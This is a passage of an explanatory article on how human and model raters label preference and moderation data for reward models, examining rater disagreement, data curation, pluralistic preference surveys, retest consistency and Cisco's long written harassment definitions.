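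The company that manages the raters may also affect how strong their judgments are. Scale's raters most often called one response "better", while raters at Translated, which handled the other languages, most often gave judgments that averaged near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale may have "explicitly or implicitly" trained its raters to give stronger judgments, though easier prompts could also explain the difference. Nvidia's training method gives a "better" label twice the weight of a "slightly better" one, so a habit that raters picked up from their instruction could affect the reward as much as a real difference in strength of preference.

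### What the discarded disagreement was about

*Diverging Preferences*, which shares three authors with HelpSteer2, examines the individual annotations behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues restored the pairs Nvidia had dropped, bringing the total to about 12,000, and inferred each rater's preference from the difference between the two helpfulness scores. Across all these annotations, weighted kappa for the preferences was 0.389.

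Raters disagreed about which response was better on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent. On 15% of pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types in four classes. A pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
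|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, garbled text and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

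In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the virtues of PostgreSQL in the first person, while the other showed a command prompt for the user to type into. The user could have wanted either. For pairs like this, keeping only the three annotations closest to each other means choosing one reading of the request and recording that raters agreed on it.

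These figures are approximate because the samples were small and the classification was only moderately consistent. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Still, errors played a part in only about a quarter of contested HelpSteer2 pairs, so a filter that removes disagreement probably also removes many pairs without errors.

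A model trained to predict average scores separated the two responses in contested pairs nearly as widely as in other pairs, as did the Bradley-Terry models in the same study. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on HelpSteer2 pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, and by 1.34 points on pairs where raters significantly preferred opposite responses.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small reward gap could identify contested pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2, even when trained on every individual label.

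Their alternative was to have the model predict a range of likely scores for each response instead of a single number. One version, which predicts how likely a rater is to give each of the five possible scores, raised the AUROC for detecting disagreement to 0.648. Another, which predicts an average and a variance, reached 0.582 and matched ordinary models at predicting which response raters preferred. A developer can therefore keep the disagreement in the data and make some use of it, although these models are still far from reliable at detecting it.

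### The case for curation

The best argument for filtering is that curated data produces better reward models. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on several datasets and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the right response higher. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 73.9% for the one trained on Anthropic's much larger HH-RLHF. But HelpSteer2 also had newer prompts and responses from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

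Liu and colleagues offer stronger evidence with Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 family of reward models. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs, more than 99% of which included text written by language models, and set out to correct the labels in two stages.

In the first stage, language models described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what users would want, and how to judge that particular pair. Fewer than 20 trained raters then checked part of the data under a strict protocol. They had to look up factual claims and could consult language models, but made the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model, found the pairs where it disagreed with the checked labels, and had language models label more pairs like those, using the raters' decisions as examples. They repeated this eight times.

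In the second stage, they trained a separate "gold" reward model only on labels that people had checked. They used this model, the best model from the first stage, and further labelling by language models to sort the remaining millions of pairs. This left 26 million curated pairs.

Their main model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. In a test on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced almost no improvement. Training on the 14 million rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. Reversing the labels should not have helped so much if they had merely recorded a different but equally good taste.

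After eight rounds of the first stage, models trained on data that language models had filtered without human guidance scored about 74. Models trained on data filtered with human guidance scored 79, or 83 with reversed labels added. In a separate comparison, labels from raters who saw only the conversation and responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 when raters also saw descriptions of each pair and 3.2 when they followed the full protocol. The protocol apparently helped raters notice things they would otherwise have missed.

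This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2020 finding that removing doubtful labels didn't help, but the projects differed in what they removed. OpenAI's raters had already passed a demanding test, so even their doubtful labels were fairly good. Liu and colleagues started with whatever data was available online, much of it labelled by machines. They also corrected labels by checking facts, which adds information that wasn't in the original votes, whereas keeping the three closest annotations does not.

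Liu and colleagues' agreement figures need the same care as Nvidia's. Their full method matched the checked labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without language models. For objective pairs, this is good evidence that the tools help, since a rater who runs the code is more likely to be right. For subjective pairs, it may only show that the method had learned to apply the protocol. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that telling raters which qualities to look for makes their labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. They also prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs that raters couldn't decide.

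### Whose standard the benchmarks use

Most of the seven benchmarks are sensible tests of accuracy, but they don't measure what users prefer. JudgeBench and part of PPE use questions with verifiable answers. RM-Bench adds small errors to good responses and checks whether the reward model scores the altered versions lower. RMB relies on GPT-4 ratings that people then checked. A curator who tells raters to put correctness first should expect the resulting reward model to do well on these benchmarks.

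Reward-model benchmarks can also give low scores to models trained on data that reflects what users want. Nvidia's reward model for programming did badly on the coding sections of RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where only correctness counts. Wang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that their raters' attention to comments and style is closer to real software engineering. RewardBench's safety section rewards refusing unsafe requests, but LMArena visitors tend to vote against refusals, so a reward model that predicted their votes perfectly would lose points there.

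The exception is the other part of PPE, which consists of 16,000 votes by LMArena visitors on responses to their own prompts. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on many existing datasets and tested them on all seven benchmarks, so their results show how the ranking changes with the target:

| Training data | Predicting visitors' votes | RewardBench | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
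| About 100,000 raw LMArena votes | 69.4 | 74.5 | 61.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 61.5 | 83.7 | 63.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 87.2 | 68.2 |
| Skywork's 26 million curated pairs | 77.3 | 96.4 | 85.8 |

Reward models trained on Nvidia's filtered data scored higher on RewardBench and on average than those trained on the raw votes, but they were worse at predicting website visitors' choices. The raw votes had an advantage on that test because they came from the same website. Even so, anyone who chose between the datasets by kappa or average score would have picked the worse one for predicting these users' choices.

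Skywork's result in the same column is the best evidence for curation, since its model predicted visitors' votes better than a model trained on such votes. Some of its lead may come from having 260 times as many pairs. The base model also mattered, since another Skywork model of about the same size, trained on the same curated data but built on Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 70.6, barely ahead of the model trained on raw votes. But the curated labels evidently still reflected users' preferences in general. Many votes probably depend on whether a response is correct, and for those, careful checking should help a reward model predict what users want. The visitors' votes are a much weaker test of how curation affects minority tastes, because a model can predict most votes correctly by always choosing the response the majority prefers.

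## Preference surveys across countries: PRISM, PluriHarms and Community Alignment

To learn about minority tastes, researchers have to keep each person's answers instead of a majority label. The PRISM, PluriHarms and Community Alignment surveys do this. They use descriptive instructions, and their designers wanted to capture disagreement instead of training raters to agree. But an answer reveals something lasting about a person only if they would give it again, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these answers aren't preferences.

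### What each survey asked

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first described their background, their values and how they thought a language model should behave. They then had about six conversations with language models: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on something people in their community would disagree about.

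Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier scores. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

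PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people, all in the United States, rated the same 150 prompts. Raters imagined that an assistant had given a helpful and accurate response to each prompt, then scored the potential harm from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about today's weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about trafficking children across borders. Raters were to use their own values for scores in between. The researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose mostly from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree.

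For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person read 20 everyday prompts in a local language and chose their favourite of four responses to each. The survey led the researchers to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing.

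All three teams kept individual answers because they thought pooling them would hide whose values the data represents. PRISM links every score to a profile of the person who gave it. In Community Alignment, many raters judge the same responses, which shows how their opinions differ. Many raters also have several conversations, which helps train models for individual users.

### Disagreement as information about people

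Kirk and colleagues found that model rankings depended on who rated the models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, while the small French model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation may be noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings of the top ten models.

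PRISM's simulation of who gets to choose a model makes a stronger case for keeping individual answers. It had groups of 100 Americans pick one model for everybody, then measured how much various populations liked that model. All-white groups produced a slightly higher average rating across the whole population than representative groups did, but non-white participants were worse off. Anyone who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white groups.

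Li and colleagues tested whether a person's past answers help predict their later ones. They showed GPT-4.1 ratings for 100 of the prompts and had it predict individual raters' scores on the other 50. Its predictions were off by 25.4 points when the examples were average ratings and by 19.6 when they were the rater's own. Random answers couldn't have produced that improvement, so the ratings reflect something stable about the raters.

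Values may not be the whole explanation, because some people give high numbers to everything, and a model would learn this habit from their examples too. When GPT-4.1 received a written summary of the values it had inferred from a rater's answers instead of examples, its average error was 23.3 points. Li and colleagues conclude that such summaries miss part of what drives people's judgments. They could be missing how each person uses the slider. Adjusting the average ratings for each rater's general harshness would give a fairer baseline.

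Demographic information was a poor substitute for a person's own answers. Age, education, politics and psychological traits together explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% once the researchers allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27%. So a developer who hires the right mix of ages and political views will still miss most of the differences between individual raters.

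PRISM's design also makes it hard to measure how much people agree. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) partly addresses this by having new raters score pairs of responses from 100 PRISM conversations, either as text or read aloud by a synthetic voice. A single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging the scores of about nine raters raised reliability to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio.

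Each group's averages therefore looked fairly dependable, but the text and audio groups preferred the same response in only 53 of the 100 pairs. About 78 pairs should have matched if both groups had the same underlying preferences and the gaps between paired responses were as reliable as the scores themselves, though the gaps may well be less reliable. Even so, the result suggests that format is a source of variation in the ratings that a developer who collects only text will not notice.

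### When the options are too alike

Individual answers reveal differences between people only if the options give them something to disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a response that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the secular response. The agreement between two raters depends on which pair they see:

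| Pair of responses | Share choosing the more popular one | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One religious, one secular | 60% | 52% |
| Two secular, equally well written | 50% | 50% |
| Two secular, one badly written | 95% | 90.5% |

The developer can learn about faith only from the religious and secular pair, but raters agree on that pair barely more often than chance. If the developer dropped pairs with low agreement, only the pair with a badly written reply would remain. The reward model would learn to avoid clumsy sentences, and the developer might conclude that people broadly agree about how to comfort someone.

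Developers usually produce response pairs by sampling from a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The responses then differ more in wording than in values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed this using two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional and religious versus secular and rational values, and "survival" values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. When they sampled four responses from a model this way, the set included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and at least one that reflected survival values 30% of the time.

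They then asked the model to write all four responses at once and make them represent diverse values. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the request mentioned neither. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They also tried four standard methods of training models to favour each of the four values. These worked poorly with PRISM's responses, which came from 21 models, and much better with diverse responses from a single model.

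The evidence about human variation is less secure. Survey participants chose among four responses, one for each end of a value dimension, a balanced one and a model's ordinary response. The researchers scored the two ends as 0 and 1 and the balanced response as 0.5, then averaged each person's choices. In every country, these averages spread widely around 0.5. The English responses of 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the models' lowest scores.

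But each person's average rests on few choices. About 70% of the prompts concerned these dimensions, so if the two were equally common, someone who saw 20 prompts judged around seven per dimension. A person who picked at random among the three scored responses would also average 0.5 in the long run. With only seven choices, about half of such people would be at least 0.14 away from the midpoint on a given dimension. About 35% would be at or above the midpoint on both dimensions, which isn't far from 41%. The models' scores were averaged over about three times as many prompts, so chance affected them less.

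Most participants presumably weren't choosing at random, but the spread in scores still reflects chance as well as differences in values. The researchers could separate the two by calculating each person's score from half of their prompts and checking whether it predicts their score from the other half.

Diverse options can also cause problems, because a response written to represent a value may bring up that value where nobody wants it. Movva and colleagues found an example in Community Alignment, a lecture on renting clothes.

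### Answers that may not be preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argued at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that developers should check whether the answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. Their argument draws on decades of research into surveys and decision-making.

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described these answers, called non-attitudes, in 1964, after finding that the same people's answers to some political questions were only weakly correlated over time. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, because they contain no information about values.

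Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One PRISM participant rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 one time and 54 the other. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which thought came first. Constructed preferences partly reflect what a person values, but they can change with the wording or context.

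Raters may also interpret the same criterion differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical, they can disagree even if they value all three qualities equally. Clearer instructions would be a better solution than training a personalized model for each of them, which would treat a vague question as a difference in values.

In 44 cases in PRISM, one person gave the same response, from the same model and to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One participant scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to measurement problems, such as a high score for a response that only repeated the prompt, and considered one a real but unsettled preference.

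Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because they only examined cases where the scores differed. The classification also depends on their judgment of what people could plausibly care about. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about greetings and other small talk, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. They recognize that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

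Some of the changes may also have arisen because PRISM participants scored responses alongside others. A plain greeting might get 100 next to a garbled reply and 50 next to a friendlier one. Scores can also change when preferences don't. Someone who gives two responses 90 and 70 one day and 60 and 40 the next still prefers the first, so a reward model trained on preference pairs would get the same label both times.

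### Checking the inconsistency rates

For a broader estimate, Ghafouri and colleagues searched both datasets for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart:

| | Pairs of ratings | Inconsistent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.91% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.66% |

Both rates include some differences that a careful rater should produce. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those had practically identical responses, so in about half the cases people were scoring responses that differed at least a little.

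A robustness check in the same paper gives a much higher inconsistency rate for PRISM, 54.94% of 43,933 pairs compared with 19.91%, at the same threshold for similar prompts. The larger pool probably includes different models' answers to a single prompt. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts with up to four answers each, which would yield up to about 48,000 such pairs. Participants were supposed to score those answers differently if one was better. The paper's 56.4% inconsistency figure for the typical PRISM rater may also come from this pool, since it is much closer to the higher rate.

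The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven differ in harmfulness. In one pair, one prompt asks for a much more graphic description of cruelty to a cat than the other. In 106 of the rating pairs, the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful scored more than 15 points higher, as expected. The headline rate counts these as inconsistent because it ignores which prompt scored higher. Without them, about 134 inconsistent pairs remain, or 20% of the 673.

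The three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence of instability. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other, which is hard to reconcile with a settled view of harm.

However, a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent. Raters scored one of the two reactor prompts 15 points higher on average than the other. The higher-scoring prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the other asks how to maximize power output, so some raters may have seen a real difference. Ghafouri and colleagues list the reliance on one researcher and the small number of prompts among their study's limitations.

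### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The paper's most consequential claim is that inconsistency biases harm ratings downward. Raters whose inconsistency was below the median gave harm scores 13.19 points higher than the rest. If inconsistent raters are also more lenient, averaging everyone's scores would make a safety model too permissive.

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of prompts picked at random from everything the person had rated, and counted a low ratio as consistency. The measure doesn't use repeated prompts, or even similar ones.

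Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, and PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe versions. A rater who notices the difference will give more varied scores within the theme, and so may look inconsistent.

The ratio can also make strict raters look more consistent. Imagine 11 prompts whose harm runs from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with the five worst all on one theme. Two raters rank them identically and never waver, but one adds 30 points to every score and the other subtracts 30, within the limits of the scale:

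| | Scores on the theme | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.03 |
| Lenient rater | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.36 |

The strict rater seems about twelve times as consistent only because the scale stops at 100. A theme made up of mild prompts would have the opposite effect, so the overall result depends on which themes the data contains. The 13.19-point difference could be partly real, but showing that would take repeated ratings of the same prompts.

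The paper's claim that filtering raters flips 18.6% of majority verdicts is also doubtful. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two together, since 28 prompts is 18.7% of 150. If so, removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on only 11.3% of prompts.

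Some verdicts would flip even if the discarded half of the raters were chosen at random, because PluriHarms selected prompts that divide people. Removing a random half many times would show how many flips to expect by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether their filter produces better reward models.

The analysis also suggests caution about removing raters. In a model of the inconsistency ratio, the variance was 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between raters. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. If inconsistency depends more on the theme than on the rater, a developer who fires inconsistent raters may lose people with firm views on other themes. Removing or rewriting the questions that nobody answers consistently would make more sense.

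One objection to the paper is that better statistical models could account for all this noise, such as a Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability for each rater and extra terms for difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but reply that different kinds of noise need different treatment. A non-attitude should be discarded, while a constructed preference may be informative as long as the wording stays the same. That seems right, and a model can't tell the two apart unless somebody has collected repeated or reworded items. They also reply that standard noise models handle the lenient bias badly, but this depends on the doubtful inconsistency ratio.

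### Asking the same people again

A direct retest avoids many of these problems. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, is useful because its raters judged responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, so they presumably knew what they had wanted. These are the full results of the three-day retest with ten of them, who couldn't see their earlier choices:

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
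|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Guessing would produce a rate of about 41% rather than 50%, because raters could also call the responses about the same the second time, as they did for 18% of judgments in the main study. The 68.0% therefore shows that people had some stable preferences but often failed to repeat them, even for responses they had called much better.

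The sample is too small to give precise estimates. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, but they come from only ten people, so the true margin is probably wider. The gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance.

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the retest agreement rate, although that rate is sometimes taken as the maximum. A retest compares two answers that may both contain slips, while a model's prediction is compared with only one. Leaving ties aside, if people give their usual answer 84.6% of the time, two of their answers will match 73.9% of the time, but a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 84.6% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* treats the 73.9% retest rate as the maximum when judging its model's accuracy of 72.8% on strong preferences, so the model may have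 more room for improvement than the comparison suggests.

Developers could add retests to ordinary labelling quite cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would cost $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank the other raters. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 80% could easily score from 65% to 95%.

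Repeating items can reveal random slips, non-attitudes and preferences that change with time or context, but not a consistent misreading. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the developer means comforting, will make the same choice each time.

To catch a misreading of the question, the developer has to find out how raters understood it. Interviews can help, as can pairs where one response is more informative and the other more comforting. Researchers can also check for what psychologists call differential item functioning, where groups of raters who usually agree give different answers on particular items. This check fails when all raters share the misreading, because there is no other group to compare them with.

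### The rater's state

Raters' circumstances may cause another error that repeating items may not reveal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material could change what raters reward. For example, people who spend their mornings labelling violent content might prefer unusually warm and reassuring responses in the afternoon.

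If $s$ is a rater's state, the winning share that a reward model learns from is an average over states:

$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sigma\big(r_w(s) - r_l(s)\big)\right]$$

Suppose 40% of calm raters and 70% of strained raters choose the warmer of two responses. If half the labels come from strained raters, the warmer response wins 55% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.20 higher than the other. With labels from calm raters alone, it would score 0.41 lower. As with other errors that raters share, hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't correct this.

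This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who compare responses. Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in scores over sessions of 20 comparisons, but they had screened out distressing material, and such short sessions are very different from months of full-time work.

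The hypothesis is hard to test on existing datasets, which often include timestamps but usually don't record what raters saw earlier, how long they had been working, their breaks, their workload or the support they received. Recording these would let researchers check whether the same person's choices change with working conditions. The timing of retests also matters, because a rater who sees a pair twice in one stressful afternoon may give the same answer both times. Repeating the pair at the start of another day's shift would be a better test.

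## Long written definitions applied by language models

Preference surveys keep each person's answer because those answers are what they measure. A company that moderates chatbot conversations instead decides what counts as harassment and needs every rater to apply that decision. In May 2026, Berlin and Swanda reported in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that language models apply such definitions more consistently than people do, provided the definition is long enough. Both work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells this kind of moderation, so their employer benefits if models can replace human raters.

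Their raters sorted conversations into categories (harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime) rather than comparing responses, so the labels are not preference pairs. A developer can still use such labels in a reward, either by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response labelled as harassment or by building preference pairs in which a response with that label loses to one without it. With a penalty of 3 and $\beta = 1$, the assistant becomes about 20 times less likely to give a labelled response than an otherwise equal one without the label. Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles more directly. A language model consults a short list of principles to choose between two responses, and its choices train the reward model. With either method, errors in the written definitions or principles carry over into the reward.

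### What goes into a long definition

Cisco's definition of harassment is over 300 lines long. The researchers made it by merging a two-paragraph public description, a workbook of rulings that the company's human reviewers kept, and a prompt for a language model. The three sources contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticizing a public figure's work counts as harassment, so someone had to choose an answer to each question and write it down.

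The core of the definition is a test that raters go through in order. They flag a conversation only if it has all of these:

- a real target, as opposed to an AI or a hypothetical person;
- hostile personal intent, as opposed to criticism or debate;
- behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening.

The rest lists kinds of harassment, such as stalking, marks the boundaries with neighbouring categories, and gives worked examples and rulings on ambiguous cases. A "conservatism" level covers cases where raters are unsure. For harassment it is high, so raters should flag only conversations that clearly meet all three requirements.

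Each conversation gets two labels, one for the user's intent and one for harmful content. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent even if the assistant refuses. A summary of a forum thread may contain abuse even though the user who asked for it showed no such intent. A developer who uses these labels in a reward would want them separate, because an assistant that refuses a malicious request shouldn't lose reward for the user's intent.

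Berlin and Swanda look for gaps in a definition by checking where models disagree:

1. Models from several companies label 200 to 300 conversations using the current text.
2. When they disagree, a language model traces the disagreement to a section of the definition and drafts a change.
3. A person accepts, edits or rejects the draft.
4. The models label the same conversations again, to check that the change settled the disagreement and caused no new ones.

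Under rulings from this process, a threat quoted in a report or by a moderator isn't harassing content, but a user who asks the assistant to polish a threat does show harassing intent. Content analysts revise codebooks in much the same way, but then test the final version on new material. Step 4 reuses the old conversations, so it doesn't test whether the new wording works on others. Berlin and Swanda's published results, however, come from two datasets that weren't used in the revisions.

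### People and models with the same text

The first dataset was 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing AI safety. Four people labelled all of them with the full definitions. The researchers then compared three of these people with three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and counted how often each trio failed to agree unanimously about the user's intent:

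| Split decisions per 1,000 conversations | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The gaps for harassment and hate speech come from only a few conversations. People split on 17 conversations about harassment and models on 14 or 15. For hate speech, people split on nine and models on about five. The difference is real for non-violent crime, where people split on 118 conversations and models on 33.

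Much of that difference may come from a single kind of request. In one conversation a user asks how to download a copyrighted movie for free, and about 100 others are similar. The definition lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four people didn't flag these requests. If the fourth was in the trio, piracy accounts for about 100 of the 118 splits. People would then have split on only 18 of the other 292 conversations, or 6%, slightly less than the models' 8% across the whole set. In that case the difference would reflect one line that most people missed or rejected, more than any general trouble applying long definitions. A practice question about piracy, with feedback, might have fixed the problem.

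Berlin and Swanda offer a more general explanation, that people can't hold such a long document in mind, especially when they have to apply one for every category. They examined 91 cases in which the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models. People often filed a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, and didn't notice that it also met the definition of non-violent crime. They also flagged requests that merely sounded bad, such as a death threat with no identifiable victim. Models avoided the first problem because they judged each category separately and were given the whole definition each time. People could also work through one category at a time, but it would take much longer.

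The second dataset was WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Six models labelled 1,200 conversations per category, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full one, and the results were weighted to reflect ordinary traffic. The largest improvement was for harassing intent, where disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the one-paragraph definition to 0.4 with the full one, a 57-fold reduction. The smallest was for hateful content, where disagreement between Gemini and Claude fell from 2.5 to 1.7.

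The 57-fold figure probably overstates how much the models improved. The full definition excludes a lot, including fiction without a real target and insults aimed at the AI, and disagreement falls automatically when raters flag fewer conversations. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of conversations will disagree on about 95 in every 1,000. If they each flag a random 0.5%, they will disagree on about ten, although their kappa is zero in both cases. Berlin and Swanda report raw disagreement, and some of their results rest on as few as 16 cases of harassment. The exclusions settle questions on which models had differed, so some of the improvement is surely real. Kappa for each definition would be a better measure of how much.

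### The case for an imposed standard

When the goal is to apply a written policy, it doesn't matter whether raters themselves consider piracy a crime. The policy's line on piracy determines the correct label, so a model that applies it is right and a rater who ignores it has made an error. Prescriptive instructions are meant for this case, and the developer should want high agreement.

A written standard is also easier to challenge. When a label surprises someone, staff can find the ruling behind it. If the ruling is bad, they can change it and have the models relabel everything the same day. A company with human raters would have to retrain them after every revision.

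This is a strong argument, but people can only inspect a standard they can read. Cisco hasn't released its definitions, for the fair reason that they describe harmful behaviour in detail and include examples that someone could misuse. As a result, users whose conversations get flagged can't check the rule.

The labels also depend heavily on which definition the model is given. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label the HarmBench conversations with six definitions of non-violent crime, two of their own and four published by other organizations. Any two of these definitions produced different labels for 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. In generalizability theory, the version of the instructions would be a much larger source of variation here than the rater. The labels are quite reliable if the target is Cisco's policy, but less so if it is non-violent crime as people generally understand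 it, because another sensible definition would change at least a fifth of them and perhaps more than half.

### When the text is wrong

Cisco's first definition of harassment, from February 2025, excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, labels based on it missed 26 conversations that counted as harassment, 17 of them requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four human labellers had marked 23 of the 26 as harassment, so a model that applied the exclusion faithfully would have contradicted all four. By version 1.5, the share of harassment cases missed had fallen from 65% to 48%.

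Cisco's method for revising definitions is badly suited to finding this kind of mistake, because it starts from disagreement between models, and models applying a clear but wrong exclusion will tend to agree. Here, people's labels exposed the problem. But in the comparison of raters, Berlin and Swanda count people who flagged political criticism of public figures as having failed to apply the text. The study therefore treats people's labels as the standard in one part and as errors in another. Both treatments could be right, since inventing a scandal is worse than criticizing a politician, but an agreement figure can't show whether the definition or the people are wrong.

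A single dissenting rater can reveal a gap in a definition that the majority label would hide. One HarmBench request was for a persuasive article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. Only one of the four people labelled it hate speech. The definition didn't mention genocide denial, and Berlin and Swanda accept that it should have covered it.

Even a 300-line definition leaves some cases open. Across the three categories, the strongest models disagreed 191 times on WildChat, and most of the disagreements that the researchers checked by hand were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a user asks how people smoke meth. Claude treated this as a request for information and GPT-5.4 as a request for help with a crime. The definition treats a similar question about pirating software as informational, but doesn't settle whether drugs are different. Berlin and Swanda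 think such cases often depend on how suspicious a rater is of the user. The conservatism level is supposed to set this, but models interpret "high" and "moderate" differently.

### Agreement that people don't share

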